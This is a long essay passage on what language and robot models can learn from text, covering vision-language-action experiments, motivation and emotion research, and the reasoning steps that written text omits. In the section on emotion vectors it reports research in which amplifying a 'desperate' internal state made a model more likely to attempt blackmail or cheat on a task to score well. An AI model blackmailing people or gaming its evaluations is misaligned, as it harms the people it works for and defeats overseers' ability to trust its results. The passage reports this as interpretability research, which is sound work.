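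Brohan and colleagues also trained a version of RT-2 from random parameters. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with newer networks, testing them on four simulated tasks, including picking up a carrot.

| Test | Network | Success with internet pretraining | Success from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, unfamiliar conditions (Brohan and colleagues) | PaLI-X, 5 billion parameters | 42% | 9% |
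| Simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| Simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | PaliGemma, 3 billion | 55.3% | 14.5% |

In another simulated test, which set five tasks in a row, the smaller Qwen network completed an average of 3.9 tasks with pretraining and 1.4 without. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports much worse results on every benchmark it covers when training starts from random weights.

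These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because a network with billions of parameters is a poor choice when only robot data is available. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, scored 32 per cent, while the large network scored 9 per cent when it started from random weights. The comparisons also remove pictures and text together, so they don't isolate the contribution of text alone.

Black and colleagues tested more specifically what carries over from web data by removing it from π0.5's training and trying the robot in mock homes it had never encountered. This made no statistically significant difference on chores such as making a bed and putting away laundry, while removing the data from other robots made performance much worse. Without web data, though, the robot was worse at choosing the next subtask and at finding the right item when asked for a kind of object it had not seen in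 training. Each version had only ten attempts per chore. All versions also started from a network already trained on web data, so the experiment measures only the value of adding more.

Planning didn't transfer perfectly either. When the researchers let GPT-4 choose the subtasks from a list, the robot did worse than with any other planner they tried. It did best with the full π0.5 model, which chose better than even a human expert. GPT-4 was already two years old, and a newer model might plan better. But a good plan has to suit what the robot can do, and GPT-4 had no experience with this one. A small set of examples in which people had talked the robot through its chores improved π0.5's choices a lot.

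Language can also limit what a good planner conveys to a robot's controller. According to *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a planner has little influence over the details of movement if it gives the controller only ordinary task instructions. The planner can guide the robot better if the controller also accepts commands about particular motions or points in the camera image. Similarly, a person teaching a child to tie a knot will at some point stop explaining and use their hands.

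### Force, timing and dexterity

As Brohan and colleagues expected, web data did not teach their robot new movements. RT-2 could pick up a rock when someone asked for an improvised hammer, because it had practised picking things up. It performed poorly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle. A smaller version had practised pushing blocks around a table, but when it pushed a pen, the pen rolled off the edge. It also pushed a banana too far from the centre of mass. The internet contains plenty of text about rolling pens, but the model had not practised adjusting a push to how an object rolls.

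The same weakness appears in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where none of six Qwen networks stacked one cube on another in 24 attempts each, though most of them picked up an aubergine more than nine times out of ten. Kosmos-2, an older and smaller network, stacked the cube in 29 per cent of its attempts and had the best overall score on the four tasks. A network's results on general tests of pictures and language predicted its success at control in only one of the three simulated environments. This is weak evidence, because there were only nine networks and their general scores came partly from different tests. *StarVLA-α*, by contrast, found that stronger networks usually made better controllers.

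Training a network to answer questions about movement didn't make it better at controlling a robot. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 667,000 questions about real robots' movements, such as whether an attempt had succeeded. Its score on such questions rose by 60 per cent, but when they then turned it into a robot controller, it did slightly worse than the same network without the extra training. Six other training programmes of this kind, on skills such as pointing and judging distance, also failed to improve control. GPT-4's ability to rate which words involve the hands may likewise have little to do with the ability to use hands.

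The main obstacle in these experiments was vision. Freezing the image component, so that robot training could not change it, roughly halved success for the Qwen networks and cut PaliGemma's from 55 to 13 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that any unfamiliarity of the simulated pictures could not fully explain this. One network scored 27.6 per cent with its image component frozen. When they trained its language part to predict the commands in recordings of real robots before the robot training, its score rose only to 28.0 per cent. When they let the image component learn from those recordings too, the score rose to 45.7 per cent. Features good enough for describing a picture evidently lack some of the information needed to control a gripper, perhaps the exact position of an edge. This supports Erdil's side on computer vision, because it suggests that the 2012 breakthrough solved less of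 the problem of seeing objects well enough to handle them than of the problem of naming them.

Machines could still become dexterous. According to *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), even newer designs that also predict the future still need training on action data, and developers are collecting far more of it. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a Xiaomi model with over 100,000 hours of real-world movement, according to its title.

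The start-up Generalist AI has gone further by recording people instead of robots. According to The Robot Report, people wore inexpensive devices during millions of activities. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* reports more than half a million hours of data in total, and about one hour of robot data for each result shown. The company claims 99 per cent success on certain tasks, compared with about 64 per cent for its previous model (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), though some complex tasks fell short of that rate (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These are the company's claims about its own product. But if Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*, is right that the company trained the model from scratch on this data, GEN-1's dexterity may not come from a language model.

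Movement may be hard for machines because it evolved long ago or because hardly anyone had recorded it. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that robots succeeded more often when their models had trained on more recorded activity, which suggests that a shortage of data was at least part of the problem. Half a million hours of recorded activity is about 86 years of waking life, or roughly one human lifetime, whereas Cotra equated GPT-3's training text with a hundred lifetimes. By this crude count, robots have had less experience of movement than language models had of text in 2020. But a ten-year-old who can fold a shirt has been awake for only about 50,000 hours and has spent very few of them folding. Her skill is easier to explain if evolution gave her a good start.

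The people who wore Generalist's devices already had the skill, and the recordings captured enough of it for a model to copy, so Generalist reached this point without repeating evolution's search. Developers can therefore get some of what text leaves out from other records of human behaviour, but they have to make most of those records themselves.

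## Motivation and emotion

A recording of someone folding a shirt shows how her hands move but not why she is folding it. She may want a tidy drawer or be putting off a phone call. Text records motives better than it records muscle commands, because people write a great deal about what they want and how they feel, but a model could learn all of this without wanting anything itself.

Saying that a model has a motive, such as hunger, can mean any of four things. The model may *describe* hunger, such as by saying that it makes people irritable. It may *predict* what hungry people do, such as that a character who skipped breakfast will stop at a bakery. It may *act as if* it were hungry, as when it plays a starving sailor. Or hunger may *drive* it, meaning that an internal state keeps steering its behaviour towards food until it gets some, even when the subject changes. A model can learn to describe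 hunger from text, because many writers have described it. It is harder to tell how far it can learn the rest from text, especially the drive, because a good actor can behave just like a hungry person.

### What people say they want

Writers often give the reasons that their readers will accept. A man who can't stand his manager writes in his resignation letter that he is looking for new challenges. Reporting bias affects feelings as well as facts, so people write far more about heartbreak and terror than about mild contentment. They rarely record routine drives, such as shifting in a chair because their back aches or opening the fridge because they are bored. People may also be wrong about why they did something, in which case even an honest account misleads.

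A model can recover some of what these accounts leave out. The man who resigned may tell a friend the truth in a message, and novelists often give a character's real reason alongside the stated one. A model trained on enough such messages and novels could learn why people usually leave a job when they cite "new challenges".

People also fail to do what they sincerely intend. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36, a little over half as much. A model trained only on the exercise resolutions people post in January would overestimate how many of them still go to the gym in March.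 Other text records this gap, including Webb and Sheeran's paper and many jokes about unused gym memberships, so a model can learn to discount resolutions in general. It will still have trouble predicting which of two equally determined people will give up.

### Emotions as a value function

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel about a man who had lost his emotions after brain damage from "a stroke or an accident". The man was articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions do for people what a value function does for a machine.

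In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the developer scores only the finished attempt. If a model spends a thousand steps on a hopeless approach to a proof, it learns nothing from them until it hands in an answer. A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. For a situation s, it gives

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | s],

the total reward that the learner can expect from that point on. When a step leads from s to a new situation s′ and yields a reward r, the learner can compare its new estimate with its old one:

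δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose a chess player has a 60 per cent chance of winning but blunders away a rook, which cuts his chance to 10 per cent. If a win is worth 1, the value estimate V falls from 0.6 to 0.1. He has received no reward yet, so the prediction error δ is −0.5, and he can learn from the blunder without waiting for the game to end. Sutskever suggested that emotions may modulate the human value function in a way that is "hardcoded by evolution". On this analogy, the player's sinking feeling serves a similar purpose to δ.

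Text might not contain the machinery behind emotion, because writers can report a sinking feeling but not the brain settings that produced it. Sutskever said that a developer who was good enough at getting everything out of pretraining might get this machinery as well. When Patel asked whether it already came implicitly from pretraining, Sutskever replied that it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

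Two of his other remarks make the possible gap look smaller. He thinks emotions are fairly simple, perhaps simple enough to map out completely, in which case engineers might build a substitute by hand. He also thinks a learner can do anything without a value function that it can do with one, only more slowly. Developers have trained value functions for board games from the results of play, without text. Training one for everyday life is harder because there is no agreed score.

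### The man who could not choose

Sutskever's patient is probably Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot is probably EVR, the subject of a 1985 case study by Paul Eslinger and Damasio. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises that case, which includes the same brain tumour, bankruptcy and failed marriages. EVR moved in with his parents, whereas Elliot lived with a sibling, but both could be true at different times.

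Sutskever got the outline of the case right but some of the details wrong. A tumour the size of a small orange, not a stroke or an accident, had damaged Elliot's frontal lobes, and surgeons removed the damaged tissue along with the tumour. He had been a good husband with a good job. Afterwards he lost that job and several others, put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. Damasio's chapter on him doesn't mention socks, but Elliot could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance.

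Elliot had not lost all emotion. He occasionally got angry, though the anger passed at once. But he told the story of his ruin so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more from hearing it than Elliot was from telling it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that such things had once moved him but no longer did.

Elliot's test results were as good as Sutskever remembered. His intelligence was in the superior range, and he passed even the tests designed to detect frontal damage. The researchers then asked him about social problems, such as what someone could do to placate a spouse after breaking a flowerpot. He thought of as many solutions to these as other people did. When they asked what might happen next in situations such as a bank teller handing over too much money, he considered the consequences more often than others did. After one session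 in which he had listed plenty of workable options, he added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio points out that most of these tests required Elliot to reason about options without choosing one, and that they presented almost everything in words. Anyone who read only his answers would have thought him sensible. For the same reason, a model's good answers to such questions are weak evidence about motivation. They show that the model can describe and predict what people do, which Elliot could also do even though he could not run his own life.

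Damasio suspected that Elliot's emotional flatness prevented him from valuing some options more than others. His group had studied twelve patients with similar brain damage, and all of them showed both flat emotion and poor decision-making. But the same injury could cause the two problems separately.

Later studies of the damaged region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, support the idea of a value function more than the idea that emotion itself is missing. In one task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Healthy people learn to avoid the bad decks and begin to sweat slightly before they reach for one. Patients with this damage keep choosing the bad decks and don't sweat beforehand. In other experiments that Schneider and Koenigs describe, patients were less consistent than other people in their preferences among three items, and kept choosing a food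 after they had eaten their fill of it. Yet one study found that such patients had normal feelings when researchers put them in different moods, and another found that they felt normal regret after losing a gamble. A value function concerns future outcomes, and Bechara and Damasio have proposed that the region is needed for emotional responses to what is about to happen but not to what has just happened.

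### How much of wanting is inborn

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and neuroscience, thinks evolution supplied a good deal of specific machinery for motivation. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch during life, including the cortex, and a smaller part that the genome largely specifies, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The smaller part contains innate drives. It responds to conditions such as low blood sugar or pain by sending signals that teach the rest of the brain what to seek and avoid. People can write that they are hungry or lonely, but they have no access to the rules by which their hypothalamus and brainstem produce these feelings.

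On Byrnes's account, pretraining gives a model human-like behaviour without the mechanisms that motivate people to act. A child who has heard a thousand apologies still needs a reason to make one, such as guilt or the hope of getting his toy back. A model that has read a million will produce an apology wherever one usually comes next, and would then be acting as if it had such a motive.

Social motives are the hardest to explain in this way. The body can measure blood sugar, but it has no sensor for the admiration of one's colleagues, and the genome cannot specify who those colleagues will be. Later in the same interview, Sutskever called it mysterious how evolution gave people such high-level desires. Patel answered that people learn many of the particular things they want during their lives.

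Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also write about AI safety, regard human values as mostly learned. They argue that evolution could shape only how people learn and the circuitry that rewards them, not their values directly, because the genome has no access to the concepts a brain will later form. In their view, once we know how someone learns, what rewards her and what she has experienced, we can learn nothing more about her values from her evolutionary history. Someone who grows up with a dog she loves will probably not want a world without dogs, though she has no gene for that preference. Evolution also failed to make people value the spread of their own genes as such. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could come to value it, and selection could not favor those who did.

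If the reward circuitry is simple, a model has little to inherit from it. Text would be a good source for the rest of human motivation, since people write at length about the dogs, careers and causes they have learned to love.

Byrnes agrees with Pope and Turner that evolution works through reward signals and that much of the brain learns its contents. They disagree mainly about how intricate the signals are, and nobody has a complete list of them. The wide variation in what people value is evidence for learning. People everywhere care about friendship and reputation, which suggests that something more specific than a taste for sugar is inborn, but people everywhere also live in groups and could learn to care about these things from group life. The size of the genome does not settle the matter, because even a small part of its 750 megabytes could specify many drives.

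For many purposes, a model would not need these drives, even if they are intricate. A developer who wants working programs can reward the model for writing them. Human drives matter more for abilities that depend on wanting roughly what people want, such as making good choices for someone who has left no instructions.

### Predicting what people choose

Psychological experiments record what people do as well as what they say. For *Centaur* (2024; later version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 such experiments in ordinary language, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then built a model, also called Centaur, by adding parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained only the added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict the participants' choices.

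The researchers then tested how well the model predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on. They measured the average penalty, as in pretraining. The table converts this into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
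| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options, after training on two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from a law-school admission test | 19% | 15% | none available |

Psychologists had designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task, and the 57 per cent covers only the experiments for which such a model was available. Even so, Llama did nearly as well with no extra training, so ordinary pretraining alone allows fairly good predictions of choices. Training on records of choices then added about eight percentage points. Text may not contain the information behind this gain, or Llama may already have learned it in pretraining but not used it. The second explanation is plausible for at least part of the gain, because the extra training added only a small number of parameters.

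The result for logic questions is less impressive than Binz and colleagues suggest. They present it as success in an entirely new domain because Centaur did better than Llama. But questions in this admission test normally have five possible answers. If the experiment kept that format, a model that gave each answer a probability of 20 per cent would have beaten both.

Choices in an experiment are also easier to predict than motives in everyday life. The instructions for many of the tasks give people a motive, such as earning points or answering correctly. None of the tests in the table requires a model to infer an unstated motive, such as jealousy of a sister.

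The main criticism of Centaur, made in *Not Even Wrong* (2025), is that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition and would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them. The paper therefore calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The criticism is a good reason not to treat Centaur as a theory of the mind. It doesn't count against inheritance, but accurate predictions can't establish that Centaur has a drive, because having one depends partly on mechanism.

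### Looking for information

Experimenters can measure curiosity without asking people about it. In the horizon task, a player sees a few payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one choice or several. Suppose machine A has averaged 50 points over three plays and machine B gave 46 on its only play. A player with one choice left should usually take A, but with six left she may do better to try B, because she can keep playing it if it turns out to be better. Psychologists describe this with an information bonus, the number of points a player in effect adds to the value of the less familiar machine. A player with a bonus of 6 would value B at 52 and try it.

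Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the game by itself, feeding each of its choices back in as input. Centaur earned about as much as people do and showed a similar information bonus. They note that many language models don't explore in this directed way. Those models were probably trained on textbooks that explain when exploring is worthwhile, so their failure resembles that of Elliot, who knew the principles he didn't follow.

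Centaur probably learned this behaviour from its extra training, which included records of people playing the horizon task. Acting as if it were curious in a familiar game doesn't show whether it would look for information in a situation no experimenter had set up, as a child does when she opens a cupboard in a stranger's house. The three-option gambling task doesn't show this either, because Binz and colleagues used it to test how well Centaur predicted people's choices, not how it played.

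### Emotions inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model for something that works like an emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", without using the word itself or a synonym. As the model processed the stories, they recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its next prediction. For each emotion e they calculated

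v(e) = average activation in stories about e − average activation across all the emotions.

The researchers removed some patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left them with a direction in the network's activations for each emotion, which they called an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user wrote that he felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wanted more, the "terrified" vector was much more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the message was otherwise identical and cheerful.

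To test whether the vectors affect the model's behaviour, the researchers had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and rated each activity by the Elo system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then added an emotion vector to the activations while the model read about half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

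These were only answers to questions about preferences, and Elliot's case shows how little such answers can reveal. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report effects on conduct in safety tests. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to attempt blackmail or to cheat on a task to get a good score. Strengthening the "calm" vector made both less likely. So the model not only describes emotions but also acts in some ways as a person with the emotion might, and an internal state is part of the cause.

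Much of this seems to come from pretraining. The researchers found similar patterns of emotional activity in the finished model and the version that had only been through pretraining, both on neutral prompts (a correlation of 0.83) and on emotionally charged ones (0.67). The two versions also had similar preferences, except that the finished model liked harmful tasks less. Text alone could produce such vectors, since they would help a model predict text like the angry letter to a landlord. Human emotion may not be the only source, though. When the researchers asked the pretrained version about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had made to be helpful, harmless and honest. Its training text had probably included writing about AI assistants, and perhaps by them.

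The vectors also differ from human emotions. The model uses the same ones for itself, the user and characters in a story, whereas a person's own fear is unlike her knowledge that someone else is afraid. The model lacks bodily responses such as a racing heart. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it feels anything, and Stanford's Luo Lab thinks it is debatable whether such findings can teach us about emotion in brains.

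The most important difference for the question of drives is that the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has not eaten since yesterday gets hungrier even if nobody mentions food. The researchers looked for a signal that would track a speaker's mood throughout a conversation, whatever the topic. They trained a detector that did well on dialogues similar to its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and to passages with little emotion. A lasting state may exist in a form that they missed. The model also has access to earlier text at every step, so a desperate situation can go on affecting it for as long as the description remains in its context.

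## The steps that written reasoning leaves out

A desperate letter usually shows its writer's desperation, but a finished argument shows less of the thinking behind it because its author has edited that thinking out. A mathematician who spends three weeks on an idea that fails will publish only the proof that came afterwards. A model trained on such proofs has to predict their conclusions without the unwritten steps that led to them.

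### Papers, proofs and code

In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the Nobel prize-winning biologist Medawar (1964) argued that scientific papers misrepresent how scientists think. He objected to the standard format, in which the author reports results as if they had arrived unprompted and asks only in the discussion whether they mean anything. He did not accuse anyone of inventing facts. In practice, a scientist starts with a guess about the outcome, which determines which experiments to do and which observations matter. Howitt and Wilson (2014), in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”*, date the talk to 1963 and take his main concern to be that the format leaves authors no room to discuss the thoughts that led to their experiments.

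Medawar gave little evidence for his account of discovery, which he called a hypothesis for later speakers to test. He wanted papers to begin with the discussion, but a reader can often work out the guess that a paper conceals. If a biologist measured how caffeine affects sleep in mice and tested nothing else, she probably suspected caffeine from the start. It is much harder to tell what else she suspected and gave up on.

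Many failures are never written up. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments that an American research programme had accepted after peer review, so they knew about the unpublished ones too. Researchers were 40 percentage points less likely to publish an experiment that found no effect, and 60 points less likely to write it up. Journals can't be the only cause, since many researchers gave up before submitting anything.

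Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, estimated how much this distorts psychology by comparing 152 ordinary papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, which would account for part of the gap. A model trained only on ordinary papers would still predict that psychologists' hypotheses are almost always right. Adding this study to the training data could correct that general error, but the data still wouldn't show which ideas had failed.

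Mathematicians publish their reasoning in more detail than most people, but their papers still leave out much of their thinking. Thurston observes in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in a few minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which specialists may need days to understand. In conversation, mathematicians draw, gesture and find out what the other person is missing, whereas in a paper they translate their ideas into symbols that readers have to translate back. Thurston reads papers for the thoughts "between the lines". Once he has found the idea, he often feels it would be easier to write out the formal part himself than to decipher the published version.

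Thurston lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and what a curve looks like under stronger and stronger microscopes. The differences between them start to disappear when someone writes a precise definition. Some results that everyone in a field accepts may have no written source, and he learned as a student that he had to ask people about them.

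He also tried to write down his real thoughts. While working on three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to about 1,200 people. Many replied that the notes were inspiring, but that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. Unlike a formal paper, the notes conveyed the ideas behind his work but left out some of the steps.

Thurston was defending his own work, which the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited as an example of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget this context. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Thurston thought that documents matched people's thinking more closely in algebra than in geometry, so the size of the gap probably depends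 on the subject.

Computer code has a similar gap. Karpathy told Patel about nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Programmers build such a program by getting one piece working and growing it from there, rather than writing it from top to bottom. The finished repository doesn't show that order, so a student wouldn't know where to start. Karpathy thought a video of the building process might help. Many repositories keep a history of changes, which gives a model more to learn from, but programmers tend to save code once it works and often merge a day of failed attempts into one change.

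Some writing does record failed attempts. People who ask for help on programming forums list what they have already tried. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited others to prove a theorem with him in the comments on his blog, where the failed ideas are still visible. A training corpus therefore contains examples of people reasoning and making mistakes, but it contains far more examples of finished work.

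### What people say about their own thinking

Authors could describe their thinking afterwards, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that such descriptions are often wrong. One of its best examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room containing poles, pliers, extension cords and other objects, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord. Maier then asked for another.

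Most people could not find the remaining solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they were stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. When he asked how the idea had come to them, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left to try, and a psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

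When Maier kept asking, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may have been guessing. Before the real hint, Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew did not help anyone solve the problem. All the people who saw this said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by picking a plausible cause. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. A model trained on such explanations would learn which causes people find plausible,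 and these are a poor guide to how people make a judgement or have an insight.

These results warrant some caution. Maier used only one problem, and people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words. Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions had been no more accurate than the participants' reports. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and suggests that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand of them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection misidentify what introspection is supposed to observe.

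The most useful reply, Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), proposes a model of when people can report their thoughts correctly. In this model, people can report whatever they are attending to at the time. Thinking aloud during a task is therefore fairly reliable, as is answering a specific question immediately afterwards. But people who are asked *why* they did something may never have attended to the information they need, and then they have to make up an answer. For example, one boy learned to predict from patterns when he would win on a wheel of fortune, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description.

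People who think aloud mostly act as they say they will. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people stated the rule they were using before they sorted each card. They put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Even a faithful record of someone thinking aloud has gaps. People can't report how they recognise something instantly, and they stop reporting steps that practice has made automatic, as the surgeons did when they taught. They also tend to go quiet when the task gets hard, which is when their reports would be most useful. Writing may omit even more than speech. One study that Ericsson and Simon cite found that people taking a creativity test gave markedly different answers in writing than aloud, apparently because writing made them evaluate and censor their ideas.

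### Why a model needs the steps

Missing steps matter more to a language model than to many human readers, because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Its network is a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one below. After one pass through the stack, the model has to give its probabilities for the next token. If a calculation has many stages that each depend on the one before, there may not be enough layers to finish it. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the next pass can take that result as input. People use paper the same way when they multiply large numbers.

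Suppose a textbook leaves out three lines of algebra between two equations. During pretraining, a language model has to predict the second equation without those lines. It can't write them out first, so it has to do the algebra within its layers or guess.

Let x be the text so far, y what comes next and z the latent steps between them. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over every possible z. For each possible set of steps, the formula multiplies the chance of those steps by the chance that they lead to y.

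Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each step of a three-step problem right when the earlier steps are right. It will write a correct solution with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the same model had only a 0.2 chance of being right when it answered at once, writing the steps would make it more than three times as likely to succeed.

This is possible because a model's probabilities need not be consistent, and the two sides of the formula are guaranteed to be equal only when they are. The model calculates its immediate answer and its step-by-step answer differently, and the immediate one may be much worse. Working in steps doesn't guarantee success either. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a sixteen-step solution is right only about 19 per cent of the time, so the assumed leap would do slightly better.

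In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) suggest another reason why steps help, besides the number of layers. Each document covers only a few closely related topics. An encyclopaedia's article on France names the capital, and its article on Paris describes the climate, but perhaps neither mentions "the climate of France's capital". A model can connect the two by writing "Paris" first.

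To test this idea, they built artificial worlds of 100 variables, each equal to 0 or 1 and influenced by some of the others. They trained a small language model from random parameters on a million samples from a world. Each sample listed the values of a few closely connected variables, in lines such as "X42=1". They also chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never put both members of a pair in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one member and compared its probabilities for the other with the true ones.

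When the model had to answer immediately, it did badly and tended to give the variable's overall frequency, as if the clue were uninformative. It did much better when it could first write down the values of other variables, and it did about as well choosing these variables itself as when the researchers chose the best ones for it. Writing down irrelevant variables did not help, although it gave the model just as many extra passes, so in this experiment the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation.

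The benefit of writing steps depended on the data. It made little difference when each sample contained nearly all the variables. When samples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the model never learned links that it could chain together. With well-chosen local samples, a model that wrote steps came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even though it had seen the critical pairs together.

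Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that these worlds are far simpler than anything people write about. But the experiment shows that a model can construct a chain of reasoning that no training document contains, provided that different documents contain the links. If that holds for ordinary text, a model need not be trained on the latent steps behind an argument to reach the same conclusion by reasoning.

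### Buying the steps and inferring them

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, offered to pay for writing that included the author's thoughts. For its Visible Thoughts Project, it wanted long text-adventure stories with the thoughts behind each passage written down. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories of about 1,000 steps, and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce them on a larger scale. MIRI mainly wanted to make models whose reasoning people could read. The price, about $20 a step, shows how scarce it considered such writing.

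Developers soon found cheaper ways to get models to write out their steps. Early in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a large model would do so after seeing a few worked examples, and that this improved its answers. The same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, which lets a model make its own training data. The model writes out reasoning for a set of questions, and the developer keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer. For questions the model got wrong, the developer reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it. The model then trains on all the reasoning that reached the right answer, and the cycle repeats. On a test of common sense, a model called GPT-J scored 72.5 per cent after training with STaR, compared with 60 per cent after training to give answers directly.

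STaR needs questions with known answers, which ordinary writing seldom provides. Quiet-STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, can use any text. The model generates a short hidden thought at each token, and training rewards the thought if it makes the following words easier to predict. After training on web text, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on primary-school maths problems without being trained on them. That score is very low by current standards, but the model had learned to produce useful thoughts from text that did not contain them.

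The next method works backwards from what people wrote. Ruan and Band (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a much longer process of human thought. They add plausible thoughts to the text and train a model on both. The same probabilities as before describe the inference:

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x).

The unwritten steps behind a passage are most likely those that would follow naturally from the text before it and lead to the passage itself. They are easier to find once the passage is known, much as it is easier to explain a grandmaster's move than to think of it.

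Ruan and Band ran their experiments on mathematics. A model trained on the original text scored 5.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, while one trained on the same amount of original text with inferred thoughts added scored 25.4 per cent.

Part of that gain may have come from the model that supplied the thoughts. If a stronger model explains each passage, a weaker one can learn from the explanations whether or not they resemble what the author was thinking. Ruan and Band therefore also tried the method without a strong teacher. The model proposed thoughts for each passage, favoured those that made the passage more probable, trained on the result, and then repeated the process with its improved abilities. This approach, called expectation–maximisation, also improved the model over several rounds. That result is better evidence than the first that the original text contained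 usable traces of the missing steps.

*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tried a similar idea on a larger scale, with up to 100 billion training tokens. Adding generated thoughts made training about three times as data-efficient, and the largest gains were on tasks that require a lot of reasoning. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts at suitable points in a passage without changing the original words. Both methods use another model to write the thoughts, so it is again unclear how much the student learns from the text and how much from the teacher.

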